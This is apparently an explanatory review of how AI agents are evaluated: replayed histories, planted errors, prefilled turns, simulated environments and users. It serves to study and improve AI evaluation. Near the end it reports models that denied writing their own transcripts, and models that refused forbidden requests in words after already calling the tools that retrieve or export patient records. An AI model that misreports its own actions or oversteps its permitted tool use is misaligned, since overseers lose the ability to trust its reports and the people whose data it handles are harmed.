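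Lu and colleagues use a stricter rule in their metric, Semi-Online Performance. They also keep the model's own actions and reasoning in the history, but they end the run at the first mismatch. In the example, the run would end at the refusal, with one of three steps completed. They report the average progress through a task and the share of tasks completed without a mismatch. That share estimates the product of the policy terms along the recorded trajectory, with the model's own reasoning in each history.

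In GUIEvalKit, switching from ordinary to semi-online evaluation raised average step accuracy on five benchmarks for all eight models tested, by between 0.05 and 3.7 points. But both versions use recorded screens, so neither can give credit for a different valid route or for a mistake that the agent would have noticed and undone. These are the main explanations for the live gains of UItron and SeeAct. GUIEvalKit's rule also removes mistakes from the history, so it can't be used to measure how an agent behaves after reading its own errors.

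### Two correlations with live success

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* compares both kinds of step accuracy with live success on AndroidWorld for six models.

| Model | Ordinary step accuracy | Semi-online step accuracy | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
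| UI-Venus-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Semi-online step accuracy correlates more strongly with live success than ordinary step accuracy does. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit explains, is 0.62, compared with 0.48 for ordinary step accuracy. Spearman's rank correlations are 0.77 and 0.66, respectively.

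Six models are too few to establish that one measure is better. With six points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 ($R^2$ = 0.62) runs from about −0.06 to 0.98. The advantage in $R^2$ also depends on the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without it, $R^2$ is 0.65 for the semi-online measure and 0.67 for ordinary step accuracy.

Semi-online step accuracy has the higher rank correlation only because it ranks Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking above Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while ordinary step accuracy ranks it below. But *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* gives two semi-online scores for the 4B model, 57.7% in the data for this comparison and 54.8% in its main results. With the lower score, the two measures rank the six models identically, and the semi-online $R^2$ falls to 0.54.

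Lu and colleagues report a far stronger result for their own metric, an $R^2$ of 0.934 with AndroidWorld, compared with 0.470 for ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl and 0.398 on GUI Odyssey, another recorded dataset.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from 0.62. *UI-S1* reports both a semi-online score and an AndroidWorld score for eleven models. If the semi-online score is the average of progress and completed tasks, all eleven give an $R^2$ of only 0.57. Qwen2.5VL-32B, for example, fits the pattern badly. It has almost the same semi-online score as AgentCPM-GUI-8B but succeeded on 31.5% of live tasks, compared with 16.4% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

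Among the nine models that also have a step accuracy on AndroidControl, the semi-online metric still predicted AndroidWorld success better than step accuracy did ($R^2$ of 0.71 versus 0.50). However, five of the nine are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and Lu and colleagues trained two of those five with a method based on the same matching rule as the metric. Those two did well on both the metric and AndroidWorld, which strengthens the correlation but is little evidence of how the metric would rank unrelated models.

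The two tests also use different recordings and scoring rules. Lu and colleagues use only AndroidControl, whose tasks are in English, while GUIEvalKit averages over five benchmarks, two of them in Chinese. Ending the run at the first mismatch may bring the score closer to task success, because a step then counts only if the model got every earlier step right. But this can't be the whole explanation, since GUIEvalKit's measure of progress through a task had an $R^2$ of 0.54, lower than the 0.62 for its step accuracy.

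## How the content of the history changes behaviour

A researcher who prepares an agent's requests in advance has to choose the history the model will see. That history may contain no mistakes, give all the relevant information in one message, or include turns that another model wrote. Each of these choices changes $h_t$ in $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, so the same model can act quite differently.

### A record without mistakes

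A live agent's history includes its own errors, whereas logs of expert runs contain few errors and one of the semi-online methods removes the tested model's errors as they arise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how errors in the history affect a model, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it reads one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the totals are 88 and 57.

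Most of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. One possible reason is that the history gets longer. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones.

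To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one old mistake didn't make every later turn wrong. For example, if the history shows 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, the correct answer is −4.

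Let $A_t(e)$ be the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The loss of accuracy by turn 100 is then

$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \left[A_1 - A_{100}(0)\right] + \left[A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)\right]$$

The loss with an error-free history, $A_1 - A_{100}(0)$, measures the effect of length. The additional loss when the history contains errors, $A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)$, measures self-conditioning, because the two histories are nearly the same length but differ in their errors.

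Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Their plots, which don't list exact accuracies, show that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with no errors in the history, and fell further as the error rate rose. Larger models were less affected by length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors increased.

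With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. It may also help that the software deletes old thinking from the history, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

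Visible reasoning also makes errors harder to inject. If a researcher changes an answer but leaves the correct reasoning above it, the history contradicts itself, and the experiment may measure how the model handles contradictions.

### Later evidence on errors in the history

Nobody appears to have rerun this experiment on newer models, but some 2026 studies come close. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, followed it with a wrong answer presented as the model's own earlier reply, then repeated the problem. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy dropped by an average of 37%. It dropped for all three models, including Gemini, which could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, so reasoning evidently doesn't protect a model from every kind of bad history.

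Models can easily copy the wrong answer in this setup, whereas Sinha and colleagues' models had to do a new sum on every turn. Copying seems to explain much of the effect. Nam and colleagues also gave seven small open models four-option science questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option planted in five earlier replies. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the planted option 65% to 94% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked a wrong option at random.

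A model can also carry a wrong value forward without making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a list of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the history by 10, about 100 steps into the run. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, counting on from the wrong number would add no further errors, so researchers have to specify whether they score each update or the resulting value.

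Agents may react differently to their own errors than to planted ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice and correct artificial mistakes, but the skill transferred poorly to mistakes the models made themselves (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). Their experiment concerns training, but it is a reason not to use experiments with planted errors to estimate the size of an effect in live runs.

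The evidence for agents is mostly descriptive. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and only an experiment that changes the history could distinguish this from self-conditioning.

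A clean record is still the right history for estimating how often an agent gets through a run without a mistake, provided the record's wording resembles the agent's own. It can't show what the agent does after its first mistake.

Deleting errors from the history may not always help the agent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small-model agents that repeat tool calls that have just failed, points out that clearing the context also removes information about what went wrong. If the refund agent searches for an order with the wrong customer number, the error message may lead it to the right one.

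Some fixed-phase designs replace the history with a summary that code keeps up to date. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested an ideal version of this. Three older models tracked budgets, stocks and similar quantities through 100-turn conversations, with questions of matched difficulty throughout. When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When they saw an exact summary of the current state instead, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher than with the full conversation. The summary is shorter, contains none of the model's replies and is always correct, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped. But a batched study that uses such summaries could greatly overestimate how well an agent performs when it has to keep track of the state itself.

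### All the information at once

A researcher can avoid a history altogether by putting every fact into one prompt, as in the acting phase of the fixed-phase refund study.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving a model all the facts at once with giving it the same facts one at a time. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving maths problems, describing data and summarising documents. They took each task from an existing benchmark and split its instruction into pieces they call shards.

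In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it takes him to have 60. The full condition uses the original wording. In the sharded condition, a second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn: the question, the snowball fight, the rate, the target and finally the melting. The concatenated condition lists the same five pieces in a single message.

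Sharding changes both the wording of the task and the way it reaches the model, so the concatenated condition is needed to separate their effects. If rewording the task had lost or obscured information, a model would do badly on the concatenated version too. If a model does well on both single-message versions but badly on the sharded one, the turn-by-turn delivery must be causing the poor performance.

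Average performance was about 90% in the full condition and 65% in the sharded condition. According to a summary on Papernotes, concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, which would be about 86%. By this rough calculation, rewording accounts for 4 of the 25 points lost, and delivery over several turns accounts for the other 21. Every model did worse in the sharded condition, and performance dropped even in conversations of only two turns.

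Laban and colleagues also describe the drop as 39% on average across the six tasks. This is larger than the 28% drop from 90 to 65, possibly because they averaged each task's relative drop. For example, if one task falls from 100 to 90 and another from 40 to 10, the relative drops of 10% and 75% average 42.5%, but the average score falls by only 29%.

The main cause, according to Laban and colleagues, is that models answer too early and then rely on what they have said. In the snowball problem, a model given the rate and the target but not the melting can calculate that Jay needs three hours. The last piece of information, the melting, raises the correct answer to five hours because only 12 snowballs survive from each hour's work. The model may then adjust its first solution badly instead of starting again.

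Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best conversations on a task were only slightly worse than their best single-message answers, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Models that were reliable with a single message became about as unreliable as the others over several turns. A single-prompt study could therefore correctly show that a model can do a task but give the wrong estimate of how often it would.

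Şenol tested whether the model's own replies are the cause, using 48 of the sharded maths tasks. The test kept all the user's messages separate but deleted the model's replies in one condition.

| Model | Solved with its own replies in the history | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

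The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance. Mistral-7B often repeated that it needed more information, even after the last message had supplied it, and seemed to be imitating its earlier replies. Part of the gain from deleting those replies may come from the shorter history.

Later models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The retest compares sharded with concatenated prompts, so its baseline may differ slightly from the one used for the 39% figure.

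One cannot correct an agent's score with these percentages. The simulated user controls when each fact arrives, whereas the refund agent can fetch the order and the rules before making a decision. The results apply most directly when only the customer knows the missing facts, as in the τ-bench tasks. A study that puts those facts in the first message removes one way live agents fail, which is by answering before they have the facts.

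### Turns that another model wrote

In most replay studies, a different agent produced the actions and messages in the history, but the request labels them as the tested model's own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models notice this. A prefill is text that a researcher places in the model's side of the conversation, and prefill awareness is the model's ability to distinguish such text from its own output.

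One study started with 1,527 harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that the tested model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. It then inserted text in favour of one of the options as part of the model's thinking, the beginning of its answer or a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, the study asked the model whether it had written everything itself (detection) and checked whether it returned to its usual preference (resistance).

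Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that opposed its preference in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never disowned text it had written itself (a 0% false positive rate). With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its thinking.

A model can resist a prefill without detecting it. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the closest match to a replay study, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without reporting anything odd in 28% of cases. It reported the insertion but went along with it in only 4%. Asking a model whether its history looks genuine is therefore a poor test of whether the history has affected its behaviour. Resistance does not prove that the model recognised the insertion either, since a model with a stable preference may return to it regardless of who wrote the earlier reply.

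Some safety tests begin with a recording of an agent doing something seriously harmful and measure whether the tested model carries on. These tests can underestimate the risk if the model recognises that the recording isn't its own. Suppose a model would continue its own harmful run 30% of the time, but would continue only 5% of the time when it recognises that the run isn't its own. If it recognises 80% of the recordings, the measured rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, a third of the rate in a live run where the model itself had started the harmful behaviour.

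Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the recordings in a test of this kind. This figure has no control for false positives, because it is hard to get a model to produce seriously harmful runs of its own for comparison. If Opus 4.5 would also disown 88% of its own harmful runs, the result would show a tendency to deny bad behaviour rather than any recognition. This is a realistic possibility because, on software-repair runs, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successes, and some other models were more willing to claim successful runs than failed ones.

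In a better-controlled test, Wang and colleagues took fixed conversations and replaced one reply with text from another source. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at detecting the replacement. Given one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replacement, and they rarely did.

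When models judge whether they wrote a text, they sometimes rely on clues unrelated to authorship. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed how often models denied writing the text. A replay study can introduce such clues by accident, so researchers should compare its raw requests with those of a live run.

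### How a model's own text affects its next words

A foreign history can influence a model even if nobody asks who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token. They used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely.

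Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Across the study, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text. The effect grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models and in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

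In another experiment, Llama-3.1-70B was asked either to describe haggis or to think of any food, and in both cases it had to continue an answer that opened with the same few words about haggis. The model was more uncertain about the rest of the answer when it had been free to choose the food, and the same happened with sports, inventions and five other subjects. This is probably because the model selects a topic before it writes its first word, and the supplied opening conflicts with that choice.

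When a chat model reads another agent's log, it may spread its probability over more actions than in a live run. Replay would then overstate how varied its behaviour is and might lower its step accuracy. This is an inference, because Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and did not test agents whose histories mix their own text with tool results. They also found that the model's explicit reports of prefilled text and the change in entropy depend on different internal mechanisms. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that detection and resistance often occur separately.

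### The case for supplying the same past

Supplied turns also give a researcher experimental control, because every model starts from the same point. If models $A$ and $B$ run live, the difference in how often they choose an action $a$ at step $t$ is partly due to their different histories:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_A^t}\left[\pi_A(a \mid h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_B^t}\left[\pi_B(a \mid h)\right]$$

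With histories from a common source $\beta$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\beta^t}\left[\pi_A(a \mid h) - \pi_B(a \mid h)\right]$$

and only the models' responses differ. The shop could use this to compare how two agents respond to a customer's third appeal, even if one of them usually ends the conversation after the first.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, use supplied turns in this way to test base models, which often can't start an agent task from instructions alone. They give every base model the same first three steps from an instruction-tuned model's run, after checking that these steps don't reveal the solution. Each model then continues live for up to 30 steps. The six models solved 7% to 38% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one agent program and 4% to 39% with another, and the two rankings largely agreed.

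The design limits the usual problems of replay, because the environment responds to everything the tested model does after the third step. The supplied steps may still help some models more than others, for example by opening a relevant file that a weaker model would not have found. The success rates therefore measure how well models do with a little help. Models' reactions to text they didn't write are probably a minor concern here, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that base models showed no preference for their own text.

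With chat models, an identical history is not equally familiar to every model. Suppose the shop measures how often two agents fetch the refund rules after a supplied opening, and obtains these results:

| | Opening written by A | Opening written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A fetches the rules | 90% | 80% |
| Agent B fetches the rules | 75% | 85% |

A would lead by 15 points in a study that used only A's openings, and B would lead by 5 in one that used only B's. Averaged over both, A leads by 5 points, and each agent does 10 points better after its own opening. Gonuguntla's swap experiments mix these two effects, because the new model differed from the old one and also continued text it hadn't written. A researcher who can't test every combination could take the openings from a third model so that neither agent continues its own text, although the third model's style may still be closer to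 one agent's than to the other's.

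## One model call in place of a whole episode

When one model call replaces a whole episode, the researcher supplies no history and so doesn't have to decide whose text goes into it. In a refund case, the model can write everything that happens, including the customer's messages and the database's answers, but then it invents the facts on which the agent's decisions depend. Alternatively, it can read the customer's request and state what the agent would do, describing a tool call without making one.

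### One writer for every character

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared written episodes with conversations between separate agents. They used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social scenarios and 40 characters with secrets and private goals. In one scenario, one character is selling a chair for $100 and another wants to buy it for $80.

In AGENTS mode, two copies of a model play one character each, see only that character's goal and secrets, and take turns. In SCRIPT mode, the model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation in one call. MINDREADERS mode keeps the separate agents but shows each one the other's private information. Comparing the three modes helps separate the effect of seeing both characters' private information from the effect of writing the whole conversation in one call.

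Each model produced 450 conversations in each mode, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters reached their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Model | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Both models scored highest when they wrote both sides of the episode alone. Sharing the private information accounted for 0.81 of Mixtral's 0.91-point gain, but only 0.50 of GPT-3.5's 1.49-point gain. The rest of each gain came from having a single writer.

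Two of the tasks show how the single writer's conversations differed from those between agents. In one, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and have to find the friend they share. The shared name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in SCRIPT mode and 39% of the way through in AGENTS mode. The writer could see both lists, so its characters tended to name the right friend almost at once. In the other task, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price. They agreed on a deal in 94% of the scripts but only 30% of the conversations between agents, who often walked away.

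A study of how often negotiations succeed would therefore have reached very different conclusions in the two modes. Zhou and colleagues had no human negotiators for comparison, so the 30% isn't necessarily closer to what people would do. Human raters found the scripts more natural than the AGENTS conversations, which were wordy and repetitive. Naturalness is evidently a poor guide to whether the characters in an episode used only information they could have had.

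The scripts were also flawed as training data. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of them and ran it again in AGENTS mode. After training, the model closed 93% of deals, but it barely improved on tasks such as finding the mutual friend. It had learned to name a friend early, even though it couldn't see the other agent's list.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are now very old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on current models. Newer studies show that models still struggle with divided information. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), splitting information among team members made coordination harder, although exploration helped close the gap. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) found persistent weaknesses in groups of three to five agents that had to decide which private facts to share and with whom. Neither result shows how much better a single writer would do.

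A model that writes a whole episode in one call has to track what each character knows, which is also difficult for models. In *DIAMONDs* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 80.0% of questions about a conversation as a whole, but only 55.1% of questions that depended on what one participant knew.

Seeing both people's information can make a model worse at a task. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) tested whether three models, including GPT-5, could detect misunderstandings between two people with different maps. In the cases that contained a misunderstanding, the models were right at least 92.6% of the time when they saw only the map of the person giving directions, but at most 43.0% of the time when they saw both maps. A model that writes the whole episode in one call also sees both sides, so it might leave out misunderstandings that separate agents would have had,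 though the study didn't test writing.

### When a model takes its own action as evidence

A written episode can also go wrong when the writer has no private information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two failures that can occur when a model trained to predict what people do starts acting in their place. A larger model trained on more of the same data would still have both, because they come from what the data contain.

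The first failure, which they call auto-suggestive delusion, arises when the people in the data knew something that the data leave out. Their example is a trader who always knows whether a stock will rise or fall. The record shows only that the trader bought or sold and made a profit each time. A model trained on this record correctly predicts that the trader will profit either way. If the model then trades by itself, it has to guess and profits only half the time. But it still predicts a profit after every trade, because it treats its own purchase as evidence that the stock was about to rise.

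The refund logs could have the same problem. Suppose 70% of customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one, and the clerk sometimes promises a refund before the log shows any lookup. The clerk does this only after checking the order on another screen, so every promise in the logs is correct. The model learns that

$$P(\text{entitled} \mid \text{promise}) = 1$$

In a written episode, the model might have the agent promise a refund first and look up the order afterwards. It then has to invent the order record, and it writes in a recent delivery date because recent delivery dates follow promises in the logs, so the episode always ends well. A live agent that made promises without checking would be wrong in 30% of cases, because a promise doesn't change the date in the database. The written episodes would hide the mistake the shop wants to find.

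Language models may do something similar when they answer questions. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a paper. The guess becomes part of the model's input, and the model may then treat it as fact in the text that follows.

The second failure, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the model's future actions. Suppose a player makes three choices, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

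Now train a model on players who choose at random, and ask it for the moves of a player who wins. Random players who start with a diamond go on to win only a quarter of the time, because they rarely play the other two. The model therefore computes

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

and starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It would have played the remaining diamonds perfectly, but it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game. Overall, it wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games instead of all of them. An agent with this failure avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

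Training on its own runs, with real outcomes, repairs both failures. In the refund example, the model's own promises would be followed by real lookups, and 30% of these would show that the customer was not entitled to a refund. The model would learn that its promises carry no information about the order. In the card game, each round of training on the games it has won doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond:

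| Training rounds on its own wins | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The model now bases its predictions of what follows a diamond on games in which it made the later moves itself. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

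They also tested both repairs on tiny models. In the first test, a model learned from experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied and only the experts knew their settings. The trained model predicted that its own guesses would open the lock, as the experts' moves always had. Training it on its own attempts reduced its error in predicting success from 1.39 to 0.18, measured by a statistical distance called KL divergence. But this training gave it no information about the five varying settings, so it found the right combination about as often as before, in 17% of games compared with 16%.

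In the second test, a model learned tic-tac-toe from all possible games and then played against a random opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the long run.

Developers now train agents extensively on their own runs, so both failures are probably weaker in current models when they act. This training helps much less in a single-call episode, because the model isn't acting. After it writes a promise, no database returns the real date, and a recent date is still the most natural way to continue the story.

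### A second model in place of the environment

A researcher can keep the loop without building an environment by having a second model write the result of each tool call. Like a learned world model such as ADWM, this replaces only the environment terms. The second model can work from a description of the order that the agent never sees, so the agent has to look up the delivery date rather than choose it. Simulating the environment roughly doubles the number of model calls, but a researcher can still run many episodes in lockstep, with one bulk request for the agents and one for the simulators at each step.

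*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test agents on 382 professional tasks, such as triaging emergency patients and processing customs declarations. Public test environments for such work rarely exist. For each task, the simulator receives rules for its behaviour, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on how that state can change. It has no separate database, so it must infer the current state from the conversation so far.

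The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. Hu and colleagues then ran eight of the agents with two other simulators. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
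| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

Eight agents form 28 pairs. Replacing Gemini with Qwen as the simulator kept the order of 24 pairs, while replacing it with GPT-5.2 kept the order of 21, reversed six and produced one tie. Rankings therefore changed much less than success rates did, even when the average success rate fell by more than half. Hu and colleagues attribute the four reversals under Qwen to small differences between agents in the middle of the ranking. That doesn't explain all four, because Kimi K2.5 led MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points with Gemini and trailed it by 2 with Qwen.

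Three cases show how the GPT-5.2 simulator made Claude Opus 4.6 fail tasks that it completed with Gemini:

- In an emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of those.
- In a support centre, the agent had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist. GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off the staff list, so the agent chose a manager.
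- In a shop, the agent had to authorise the return of a damaged product. GPT-5.2 compared the 2023 delivery date with a current date in 2026 and refused because the 30-day return period had expired. The task had no such check.

The third case is less clearly a simulator error than the other two. Both simulators listed a 30-day return period in the order record, and many real shops would have refused a refund. But the agent's success depends on whether the simulator enforces that period, so a researcher testing refund decisions can't leave that choice to the simulator.

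Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2, the best agent, is a poor simulator. But the comparison was biased against it because they had created the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and removed those that agents never solved in Gemini's simulations. Some of the remaining tasks may depend on how Gemini tends to simulate environments. Two simulators could also agree on a ranking that wouldn't hold in a real hospital or shop, since both could make the same mistakes.

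Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared simulated results with real ones in *ENVSIMBENCH*. They gave seven models the current state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's output and every change to the state. They ran the code to get the correct answers for the 400 test cases.

The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got every change right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Their success rate fell from between 36% and 72% with one change to at most 4% with five. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right visible output 50% to 64% of the time. In a simulated shop, the agent might read that a refund had gone through when the simulator had not marked the order as refunded. The agent could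 then look up the order later and refund it again.

The scoring was strict, and some changes, such as a timestamp taken from the clock, are impossible to predict without running the code. The main results also come from models with thinking switched off. But the test was easier than a live run in one respect, because the models received the correct state at every step and their errors couldn't accumulate. If the code is available, as it was here, a researcher should run it and use a model only for the parts that code can't provide.

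The customer is usually one of those parts, and simulated customers introduce errors of their own. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then had people from four countries play the customer on 18 tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100% success in five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with participants from the United States was close, at 45.2%. But with these participants, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% on those it had completed 60% of the time. Part of the first difference is probably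 chance, because a task that fails five times might succeed on the sixth attempt. Even so, the errors were in opposite directions, so the simulated average was more accurate than the individual estimates.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a single simulated customer can't reveal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong.

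### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model what it would do takes even less compute than having it write an episode, and the answer is easy to grade. Safety researchers often test models this way, sending a harmful request as an ordinary chat message and counting a refusal as a sign that the model would not carry it out. Two studies from 2026 show that this inference can be badly wrong.

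Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them to do things the rules forbade. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it had also called the tools that retrieve and export patients' records. The study covered 17,420 runs of up to ten turns, with system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. Code checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions. A run counted as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its final message.

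GPT-5.2 had gaps in 21% of runs under the neutral prompt and 28% under the one that encouraged tools, while no other model exceeded 9% under any prompt. Under the safety prompt, GPT-5.2's rate was 7%, the same as DeepSeek V3.2's. Every model still had some gaps under the safety prompt, 219 in total. The rates are much higher as a share of refusals. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

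The refusal and the tool call come from the same run, so these figures don't compare a chat test with an agent test. The tool call comes first, so a model may retrieve the records, see what they contain and then refuse to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation, since a real query would already have reached the database. But such a model has changed its behavior during the run, which is different from saying one thing while doing another.

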